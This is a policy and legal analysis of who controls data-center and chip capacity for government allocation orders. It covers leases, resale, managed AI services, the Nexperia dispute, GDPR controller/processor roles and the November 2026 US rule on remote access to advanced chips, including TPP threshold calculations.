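A default can put a data center's chips under the control of lenders. When xAI raised $5 billion of debt in June 2025, its lenders got the right to take over the Colossus cluster and rent it out until they had recovered their money, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026). McNulty doubts that they would want to, because AI chips in data centers fail at roughly 9 percent a year, or about 49 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000, and a lender has no engineers who know the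 site. If an emergency order arrived during a takeover, the lenders might have the legal right to run the cluster but no staff able to do it.

### Leases and reservations

An operating lease is a rental for less than the equipment's useful life, so the owner expects the chips back and bears the risk that they will be worth little by then. A finance lease, such as SpaceX's with the Apollo entity, lasts long enough for the user to pay for most or all of the equipment. Under either lease, the user normally has the machines and the passwords, so the government should direct its order to the user. But a neocloud whose operating lease has two months left can't promise the government six months of computing on those chips.

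Anthropic and Google have only a contractual claim to the SpaceX capacity they reserve. Either side can end Anthropic's contracts on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus that SpaceX filed in May 2026. This resolves, for Anthropic, a disagreement among press reports about whether SpaceX could end the contracts early. The prospectus also mentions that SpaceX could reallocate the capacity to its own projects. Constellation Research reports that after 31 December either party can also end the deal for Google's 110,000 chips on 90 days' notice. Its description of the deals as "non-binding" is too strong, because each side is bound until the notice period ends.

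Ending a whole contract would be an inefficient way to free a few chips. Unless the contract allows partial termination, SpaceX could get 2,000 chips back under the notice clause only by giving up the full $920 million a month that Google pays. At about $8,400 per chip, those 2,000 chips account for roughly $17 million of that monthly payment. An allocation order could take the 2,000 chips and leave the rest of the contract in place.

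### Sublets, marketplaces and resale under another name

A customer with more reserved capacity than it needs can sublet some of it. The customer must still pay the supplier, while someone else's jobs run on the machines.

A marketplace is a website that matches people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them, sometimes for only a few hours. The chips may belong to a large data center or to an enthusiast with a dozen processors. Some marketplaces only introduce the two parties. Others also run the accounts and payments, and only these could help much with an allocation order.

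In white-label resale, a company sells computing under its own brand on machines that another firm runs, and the customer may not know whose machines they are. Red Hat's customers in the Gulf were in a similar position when the drone strikes hit Amazon's data centers, although Red Hat told them its service depended on Amazon.

| Arrangement | Who can usually move the work | Who appears in public records |
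|---|---|---|
| Chip-owning vehicle | The firm that leases and runs the chips | The vehicle; the lessee too if it is a listed company and the deal is large |
| Loan secured on chips | The borrower's operating company, until a default | Usually the borrower and the lender |
| Operating lease | The lessee | Sometimes the owner and lessee, often nobody |
| Sale and leaseback | The seller, which still runs the chips | Buyer and seller, if either publishes detailed accounts |
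| Reserved capacity | The supplier | Listed suppliers, for their largest contracts |
| Sublet | The supplier; the subtenant can only give up its share | Usually nobody |
| Marketplace | The owner of the machines, or the marketplace if it runs the accounts | The marketplace |
| White-label resale | The underlying operator, sometimes the brand | The brand |

American lenders usually file a short public notice that names the borrower and lender and describes what the borrower has pledged. The description can be as broad as "all assets", so an official can't rely on it to find which building the chips are in. A Delaware company's founding document does not have to name its owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made most of them report their owners to the government.

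Listed companies disclose much more, but the information is scattered. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* found the main facts about SpaceX's compute deals in several parts of the company's offering documents, with no page that brought them together. Executives' statements can be less accurate than the filings. According to Infobae's *SpaceX alquilará chips de Nvidia por USD 40.000 millones* (2026), Musk announced on 25 October that SpaceX had closed its chip financing, but the filing a day later described a commitment to sign a lease and warned that the deal might never close.

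### Who could free 2,000 of 10,000 chips?

Suppose a special-purpose company called Harbor owns 10,000 chips and has pledged them as collateral to a group of banks. Harbor leases the chips to a cloud company, which runs them in its own building. An AI developer has reserved all 10,000 for three years. It trains a model on 5,000 and sublets the other 5,000 through a reseller, which rents them to 40 small companies. A hurricane is coming, and the government wants 2,000 chips within 24 hours to run forecasts.

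| Party | Could it free 2,000 chips within 24 hours? | Contracts it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor | No. It has no staff or passwords, and the cloud company has a valid lease | The lease, if it interfered, and probably its promises to the banks |
| Banks | No. They have no right to the chips before a default, and would then need weeks to find an operator | The loan agreement, if they acted early |
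| Cloud company | Yes. It can stop jobs and admit the forecasters | The developer's reservation, and perhaps the lease if it limits who may use the chips |
| AI developer | Partly. It can pause its training, but the cloud company must admit the forecasters | None if it gives up its own chips with the cloud company's consent; the sublet if it takes the reseller's |
| Reseller | Partly. It can shut customers out if its software manages their accounts, but the cloud company must do the rest | Its contracts with the customers it shuts out |
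| The 40 customers | Only together. They average 125 chips each, so about 16 would have to agree | Possibly promises to their own users |

The emergency order should clearly go to the cloud company, but the company may not know enough to choose well which chips to reallocate. It can see that half the chips are running a training job and the other half are running the reseller's software. It may not see that one of the reseller's 40 customers is a clinic using its share of the chips to read patients' scans.

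The training run is probably the safer source. Taking 2,000 of its chips would stop all 5,000 until the developer had fitted the model onto the remaining 3,000. If that took a day, the developer would lose an extra 72,000 chip-hours, worth $360,000 at $5 each. Taking chips from the reseller's customers would avoid this loss but interrupt many businesses, perhaps including the clinic. A good order would require the cloud company to free the chips, the developer to save its work, and the reseller to identify any customers whose work must not stop.

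At the same price, renting 2,000 chips for 30 days costs $7.2 million, but the developer's whole reservation is worth about $1.3 billion over three years. If the developer's contract lets it cancel after a long interruption, the cloud company could lose far more than the month's rent, and the banks might then declare a default. Many commercial contracts excuse a party from performing if a government order prevents it. The cloud company would still want a written order before interrupting service, so that nobody could later claim it had acted voluntarily.

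### Four legal tests of control

The Defense Production Act can bind any capable firm, so an official doesn't have to prove that the cloud company owns anything. Other laws define control more precisely, and their tests would assign it to different parties in Harbor's case.

*Share ownership* is the simplest test of control. If two investment funds own 60 and 40 percent of Harbor, the fund with 60 percent has control under this test. That fund would know how much rent Harbor collects, but it couldn't start a weather forecast on the data center's chips.

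The *ultimate parent* is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. Since October 2023, American export rules have required a license to send certain advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is somewhere else. Harbor's ultimate parent is an investment firm, while the cloud company's is a firm whose managers could order its engineers to act. For allocation, the useful parent to identify is the cloud company's, mainly because it has the money to pay a penalty.

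Under a *majority use* test, whoever uses most of an asset controls it. US tax law applies a similar test to cars, allowing an owner to claim faster depreciation only if more than half of the use is for business. Under this test, a company can count as the controller of chips it doesn't own. Anyone writing rules on remote access to chips also has to deal with such companies. But the test doesn't settle Harbor's case, because the developer uses exactly half the chips. If reserving a chip counts as using it, the developer's share becomes 100 percent. Shares can also change overnight, so an official would need to choose a date or period for measuring them.

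The phrase *possession, custody, or control* comes from the rules on evidence in American lawsuits, which require a party to hand over documents it holds or controls. Courts disagree about what control means. In a 1999 case about citric acid, a federal appeals court in California ruled that an American accounting firm did not have to produce documents held by its Swiss affiliate, because it had no legal right to obtain them. Federal courts in New York have often asked instead whether a party has the practical ability to get the documents.

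The two versions could lead to opposite results for chips. The cloud company arguably has no legal right to take back capacity that the developer has reserved, but in practice it can do so within minutes. Practical ability is therefore the better test for identifying who can carry out an allocation order. However, it can also cover too many people, such as a maintenance contractor abroad who has an administrator password but no authority to use it against the client's wishes.

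The phrase "possession, custody or control" also appears in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they hold or control, even if they store it abroad. Congress wrote that foreign reach into the text of the CLOUD Act but did not do so for the allocation power.

### The Affiliates Rule and the 50 percent line

The Commerce Department's "Affiliates Rule" is a recent attempt to base a large system of export controls on ownership. The department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a license. Before the rule, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's subsidiary if it was a separate legal entity and not on the list itself. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) explains that officials wanted to stop listed companies from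 getting around the restrictions through such subsidiaries.

The rule restricts any entity in which one or more listed entities own a combined 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the department that runs export controls. Stakes of 30 and 20 percent are therefore enough if listed entities hold both. The rule also counts stakes held by companies that it restricts only because of who owns them. For example, if a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of a Malaysian cloud firm, the rule would cover the cloud firm, even though the listed company's share of the cloud firm's profits is only 30 percent.

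If the listed company instead owned 49 percent of the holding company, and no other owner was on the list, the rule would cover neither the holding company nor the cloud firm, even if the holding company owned all of the cloud firm and the listed company chose every director. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* confirms that control through board seats or management rights doesn't trigger the rule, though it may call for closer checks. The rule also excludes American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed company.

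The department published the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, the department extended it through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). National Law Review gives 10 January as the day the rule takes effect, but if the suspension runs through that date, the rule should take effect on the 11th. The existing restrictions on listed companies remain in force during the suspension.

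An ownership test has an advantage over a test based on who has the passwords, because exporters can often check shareholdings in registers and commercial databases before they ship. The advantage is smaller for allocation, because only someone with access to the machines can carry it out.

### Does resale hide control or add somebody to hold responsible?

One reason to distrust resale is that each sale removes information about who is using the chips. In Harbor's hall, resale makes 40 customers appear as one account on the cloud company's system. If the reseller sold to other resellers, the cloud company would know even less, and each firm in the chain could truthfully tell an official that it didn't know who was running the jobs. If each firm took six hours to answer a request, passing it through three firms would take 18 hours. A reseller may also have few assets and a foreign address,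 which makes a fine hard to collect. Some chains exist to conceal the user, as investigators suspect in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

On the other hand, a reseller has to know whom to bill. Harbor's reseller has the names and payment records of 40 customers, and probably a support engineer who knows that the clinic's jobs can't stop. The cloud company would have had little reason to learn any of this about a customer with 125 chips. Without the reseller, some of these customers would have had to rent from dozens of small providers, which an official would find even harder to locate quickly. A government could also require resellers to keep customer records, as Heim and colleagues proposed for operators.

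The case for resale is stronger when there is a single domestic reseller with good records. The cloud company can still stop a job, so an official still has someone to give the order to. The official may not know whose job it is, but a contract could restore much of that knowledge. The cloud company could refuse to serve a reseller that didn't keep an up-to-date list of customers, with an emergency contact and a note of any work that mustn't stop. If the reseller feared that the cloud company would use the list to poach its customers, it could lodge the list with the Commerce Department, which would open it only in an emergency.

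## Manufacturing and computing done on another party's behalf

Each of the 40 small companies in Harbor's hall rents some chips, so an official could ask the cloud company which ones. Many other users of compute, such as a hospital that pays for a language model's answers, don't rent chips at all. At the other end of the supply chain, a packaging firm may hold thousands of unfinished processors that it doesn't own. The hospital and the packaging firm are both parties to processing arrangements, in which one firm makes, packages or computes something on another's behalf.

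### Unfinished chips in somebody else's factory

A packager in Taiwan might receive 200 wafers for an American chip designer. Each wafer carries about 60 large dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. If each processor needs two dies and eight stacks of memory, as Nvidia's B200 does, the packager has enough silicon for about 6,000 processors, or fewer if some dies are faulty. It needs 48,000 memory stacks to finish all 6,000.

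The designer usually owns most of this material. A foundry commonly owns a wafer while making it and transfers title on delivery. The designer often buys the memory too and ships it to the packager, which charges for its work and never owns the wafers or the memory. Contracts vary, though, and an unpaid packager may have a right to keep the chips until the designer pays.

The packager has possession of the processors, but the designer tells it how many to finish, which to finish first and where to send them. If the packager ignored these instructions and gave the 6,000 processors to a hospital, the hospital would still need firmware from the designer and servers built to take them.

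A foundry has even less choice, because each wafer carries one designer's circuit from early in production. Officials could reassign the foundry's machine time next month, but nobody could turn a half-made Nvidia wafer into an AMD processor.

An allocation order for new chips should therefore normally go to the designer. A packager in Taiwan doesn't have to follow an American priority rating, but it does have to follow its contract with the designer. A designer that had to serve the health department first could change the shipping instructions the same day. An order to the packager would be more useful when two designers compete for its machines, since neither designer can move the other's order back in the queue.

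### Answers without a rented chip

A managed AI service runs a model for its customers and usually bills them by the token. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, sells access to models from several developers. The customer sends text, and the provider's software routes it to chips that already have the model loaded. Those chips process the request alongside other customers' requests and return an answer. The customer's next request may go to different chips, perhaps in another building. Some customers supply their own model but still let the provider choose the machines.

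| Arrangement | Title | Possession | Who decides the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry makes wafers | Usually the foundry, until delivery | Foundry | Designer |
| Packager finishes chips | Usually the designer | Packager | Designer |
| Provider runs a customer's model | Provider or its lessor owns the chips; the customer owns the model | Provider or its hosting company | Customer chooses the job; provider chooses the chips |
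| Provider sells a model's output | Provider or its lessor owns the chips; the developer owns the model | Provider or its hosting company | Customer chooses what to ask; provider chooses the chips; developer may forbid some uses |

Customers of a managed service are poor recipients for an allocation order because each uses so little computing capacity. If a chip serving many customers at once produces 2,000 tokens a second (an invented but plausible figure), it produces about 173 million a day. A hospital that uses 17 million tokens a day to summarise discharge letters uses about a tenth of a chip. An official would have to order about 20,000 such hospitals to stop using the service to free 2,000 chips.

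The provider of a managed service can redistribute its capacity alone. Most providers already limit how many tokens each customer may use per minute, and they can change those limits in seconds. Each request is short, so there is no checkpoint to save, and the machines don't need to be wiped if the new user wants the same model. A managed service is therefore probably the easiest kind of compute to redistribute among people who want answers from one model. Hurricane forecasters with their own software would gain less, since the provider would have to unload the model and hand over whole machines.

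An order to a managed service should also specify output. An agency that asks for 500 chips could get 500 slow ones, or fast ones running a smaller model than it needs. It would do better to ask for a billion tokens a day from a named model, with a limit on how long each answer may take.

### The Nexperia dispute

These arrangements work as long as everyone follows the instructions. A factory in another country stopped following instructions from Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors, for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2018.

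Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe and sent them to its own plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. The head of its Chinese arm said the plant accounted for about 70 percent of shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The government feared that know-how and production would leave Europe. Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order* reports that the order barred Nexperia and 30 entities around the world from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year. The order did not require any plant to supply a particular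 customer.

Separately, on 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, which handles company disputes at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive. It also put nearly all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator, according to Nexperia (2025). Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer direct its headquarters.

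China had already responded on 4 October, when its commerce ministry blocked Nexperia from exporting chips from its Chinese operations. The Dutch government had used a law about keeping goods available, but within weeks the chips were harder to get. A carmaker cannot finish a vehicle without these cheap parts, and it has to test a substitute before fitting it. Honda halted production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for alternatives, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

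Beijing relaxed the export ban after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, exempting chips for civilian use. By then Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, so the plant could export again but was running short of wafers to package. The Chinese unit complained that this was disrupting its production, and headquarters replied that the unit had ignored its instructions.

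On 19 November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its order as a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not get its votes back. In December the Chinese commerce ministry was still demanding that the Dutch revoke the order, as China Daily's *China urges Dutch government to cancel administrative order against Nexperia* reported.

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia. It found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation because US sanctions were looming. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) adds that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories, under the name Project Rainbow, to reduce the risk of being blacklisted by the US. Wingtech was already on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule, issued in the same week as the Dutch government's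 order, would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

Each half of the company then began replacing what the other had supplied. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) described the Chinese arm as speeding up its separation from the European factories. The Chinese arm's top executive claimed that it began mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the wafer cutoff, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. Headquarters has been adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at other manufacturers.

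Chinese and Dutch courts have also diverged. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ITEC. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in a Dongguan lawsuit and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to Wingtech, as reported in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), most breaches would cost €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

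Wingtech also says the officials whom the Dutch court appointed to run Nexperia proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese subsidiaries while outside investors took control of the rest. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but they accept that Wingtech now controls those subsidiaries and has in effect separated them from the group.

### What Nexperia's headquarters could and could not control

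Headquarters could stop supplying wafers to the Dongguan plant, but it could not make the plant package them and ship the chips. That required local managers who would follow its instructions and a Chinese government that would allow the chips to be exported. Each side kept the operations in countries where courts and officials would support it, regardless of formal ownership. Wingtech lost the headquarters even though it owned the shares, and the officials in Nijmegen, who ran the parent company, lost the Chinese plants.

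This shows that an allocation order may fail if it relies on a parent company's authority over a factory abroad. Suppose the U.S. government ordered Nvidia to send its next 5,000 processors to American hospitals, and Taiwan, facing its own emergency, ordered the packager to keep them on the island. Nvidia could change the delivery instructions, but the chips would stay in Taiwan. Nvidia would have less control than a parent company, because it doesn't own its packagers and couldn't replace their managers.

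Nexperia had supplied carmakers from Dongguan for years, and the breakdown came only after two governments had taken opposite sides, so the case does not show that headquarters are usually powerless. Most orders to a Taiwanese packager would probably go through, because the packager is paid to follow Nvidia's instructions and its government has strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

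The Dutch government froze the company's arrangements, which mainly required managers to refrain from certain actions. It did not order the company to supply anyone, so we can't tell from this case whether a Dutch order to ship a million transistors to a hospital supplier would have worked in the first week, before China imposed its ban.

A similar break in the supply of AI chips would probably take longer to repair, because few firms can join a large processor to stacks of fast memory. Nexperia was still rebuilding its supply a year later, even though many firms can package a simple transistor.

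Compute also differs in that nothing has to cross a border. An American cloud company can reassign its machines in Malaysia from an office in Seattle, and a ban on exporting goods would not stop it. The Malaysian government would have to cut the connection or order local staff to lock out the head office. It could do either quickly, but the head office might have hours to act first. Nexperia's head office, with chips waiting at a port, did not have that time.

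### What the November 2026 rule changed for foundries and packagers

The US government can make a Taiwanese foundry withhold chips, but it can't order it to deliver them. The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals mainly with remote access to data centers, but it also tightened controls on chips that foundries and packagers make for designers in certain countries.

Under those controls, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or finer process is a controlled data-center chip, unless an acceptable party shows otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced this presumption. The evidence is largely a transistor count, and the main limit in the 2025 rule was 30 billion, compared with the 80 billion in an H100.

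JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out who could vouch for a chip under the 2025 rule. For designers in the affected countries, two of the options have gone:

| Who vouches for the chip | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then, for designers in affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | Accepted | Accepted |
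| A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and checks the transistor count | Accepted | No longer enough |
| An approved packager that checks the transistor count | Accepted | No longer enough |

The affected countries are those in three US export-control groups, which include China, Russia and Israel, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review (2026), the rule applies if either the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in one of these countries. It therefore covers a Chinese company's design office in Munich and a Singapore design firm with a German parent.

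An approved designer is one that the Bureau has reviewed and put on a list. The list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, but no firm from mainland China. Authorized status is a temporary alternative for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants may count as authorized for 180 days.

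The rule also requires a license for controlled chips made for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going. Suppose an Israeli start-up has a foundry in Taiwan make its AI processors for a customer in Germany. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot be authorized, so even though no Chinese company is involved, the foundry needs a license unless the Bureau has already approved the start-up.

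Within a day or so, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained a US license, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The affected Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' shareholders, packagers and shipping routes more closely. Some Chinese AI chip designers had been using its 7-nanometer process until the rule took effect.

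The halt has also affected chips unrelated to data centers. TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries of phone processors while they applied for licenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). The licenses for consumer chips are expected to be granted, but nobody has given a date. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked them. TSMC hasn't confirmed this, but Kraakman's theory would predict it of a gatekeeper that faces heavy penalties and loses little by delaying a small customer.

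Before the change, a foundry could decide whether to ship a chip by counting its transistors. For designers in the affected countries, it now has to know who is ordering the chip and who owns that company. These checks would help an allocation authority because a foundry that has done them can quickly identify the designer and parent company for each batch of wafers.

An American agency would find the halted wafers much less useful, because they carry Chinese companies' circuits and the agency would lack the software to run the chips. The foundry time freed by the halted orders has some value, but TSMC will decide which customers get it.

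### Controllers and processors in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, distinguishes between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. If a shop hires a payroll firm, the shop is the controller of its employees' data and the payroll firm is the processor.

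The controller carries most of the responsibility. It must have a lawful reason for using the data and must choose a processor that can protect the data. The processor must keep the data secure, follow the controller's documented instructions, and get the controller's authorization before bringing in another processor. It may depart from its instructions if European or national law requires it, but it normally has to tell the controller first.

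Controllers and processors both have some say over the "means" of processing data, so European regulators distinguish between essential and non-essential means. The controller has to decide the essential ones, such as which data to use, how long to keep them and who may see them. The processor can choose non-essential ones, such as the hardware and software, without becoming a controller.

A company's role depends on the decisions it makes, whatever its contract calls it. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, regarded itself as a processor acting on the banks' behalf. After the September 2001 attacks, it gave the US Treasury data from its American computer center in response to subpoenas. In 2006, Europe's data-protection authorities jointly concluded that SWIFT was a controller, partly because it had made important decisions about the data without the banks.

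### The model applied to a hospital's discharge letters

Suppose the hospital that uses 17 million tokens a day is in Rotterdam. It decides to have a managed service summarise discharge letters and chooses which letters to send, so it is the controller. The cloud provider is its processor. If the provider rents machines from a neocloud that also handles the letters, the neocloud is a further processor. The model's developer may have no role if it never receives the data, but it would become a controller if it used the letters to train its next model for its own purposes.

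Suppose a flood threatens and a government with the necessary powers wants 2,000 chips to run forecasts. If the law divided responsibility for compute as the GDPR divides it for data, the hospital would have the main duty, although it can give up only a tenth of a chip. The provider, which can free all 2,000, would have the lighter duties of a firm that follows instructions. Data protection law treats the choice of hardware as a technical detail, but that choice is the main thing a government wants to change when it allocates compute.

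The GDPR's division works better for information, because the hospital, unlike the provider, knows which of its work can wait. A law on compute could therefore hold customers responsible for the accuracy of what they declare about their work, and the provider responsible for freeing the capacity. The rule on further processors would also help, because if a provider had to name every firm behind its service, officials would know whose machines to ask for.

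Such a law would also need to address the problem that SWIFT raised. If the order requires the provider to free 2,000 chips but lets it choose which customers to interrupt, the provider is deciding whose work matters less and should have to explain that decision. The provider is much closer to a processor if officials list the accounts to interrupt.

The European model suits chip manufacturing better than managed services. Under that model, an official writes to the party that decides what the work is for. In chip manufacturing, that party is Nvidia or AMD, which can redirect thousands of processors with one message to a packager. With a managed service, the official would have to send 20,000 letters to hospitals.

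## The United States rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Only the provider of a shared computing service can decide which customers its chips serve, so a rule about who may use the chips has to bind the provider. On 19 November 2026 the United States imposed such a duty on data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts which customers they may serve with chips based on US technology, including chips they bought years ago. It shows how a government can write a duty that still applies after a chip is sold, but it isn't an allocation law because it doesn't require data centers to serve particular customers.

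The rule is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the Bureau is still collecting comments. It appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and took effect that day (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for sending advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad still applied in May 2026. A Chinese company that wanted its own Nvidia cluster in Malaysia therefore needed a US license.

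The same company could rent the chips from a Malaysian operator, apparently without a license. The operator kept the hardware, and only data and results crossed the border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's 2009 advice that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology.

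Southeast Asia was the main place to build for this demand. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-center capacity within a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought a lot of it was for Chinese firms, including TikTok's creator, ByteDance, though he was partly guessing who rented from Microsoft and Oracle. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese companies that could rent chips abroad had less reason to risk smuggling them.

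The limits on buying have also loosened. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case review of exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China. The exporter has to certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making more for China won't take foundry capacity from American users of similar or better chips. This is about as close as export law comes to allocation. The rule puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones but doesn't set an order of priority among American buyers.

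The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and limited how many chips some of them could receive. It also controlled the weights of advanced AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

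According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), the Bureau also issued a policy statement on rented compute. Under the statement, a supplier to a data center that trained AI models for a Chinese company should treat that training as a warning sign that the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement made some rentals risky but did not ban ordinary ones. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and deals with rentals directly.

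### How § 744.24 follows a chip

The new control, in 15 CFR § 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows that they are for a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

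"Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, so a server maker that suspects its customer is building for ByteDance can't protect itself by not asking.

The rule can bind a foreign operator because US export law extends to chips made abroad with American technology. As National Law Review explains, such a chip remains subject to the regulations even inside a foreign-made server. Export law can therefore apply to a Japanese operator that has an Nvidia chip but no American office. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, binds companies through their business in the United States.

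For example, such an operator in Osaka might rent 800 of its 5,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to the German subsidiary of a Chinese retailer. The arrangement would need a license even if the operator had never dealt with anyone in China, because the rule covers indirect access, the German company's ultimate parent is Chinese, and the 800 chips exceed the threshold.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. A Japanese developer could therefore bring the Osaka operator under the rule by using enough of the operator's capacity to train a model for the Chinese retailer, even if the developer rented no chips to anyone else.

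The operator couldn't avoid the threshold by putting 400 of the chips in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo if it ran the two sites as one system. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital connection between the sites is enough. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted companies from the rest.

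*A change of use* can require a license even if no hardware moves. Suppose the Osaka operator bought its chips in 2024 to serve a Japanese carmaker. The carmaker leaves in 2027, and the operator wants to rent 800 of the chips to the Chinese retailer. The Bureau treats such a rental as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The operator must therefore have a license before it rents out the chips.

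This duty applies to whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even if they had no part in the original import. A lender that took over the Osaka chips after a default would presumably need a license before renting them to the retailer. American companies' data centers abroad are not exempt, so Microsoft would need one too.

Several parties may have the duty at once, which is a weakness of this approach. The Bureau places it on the data center's owner, its operator or any "other party making the transfer". If an investment vehicle owns the chips, a cloud company runs them and a reseller finds the customer, the three must decide which of them applies for the license. They can settle that by contract before an ordinary rental, but an allocation order that has to work within 24 hours should name one of them.

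### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP?

A chip's TPP comes from its manufacturer's published speed:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second.

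2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so an operator can give restricted companies access to 757 H100s without a license under § 744.24, but a 758th would exceed the threshold. National Law Review shows that the same calculation gives much smaller numbers for current chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
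| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia also sells B300s in racks of 72. Three racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, so a fourth would exceed the threshold.

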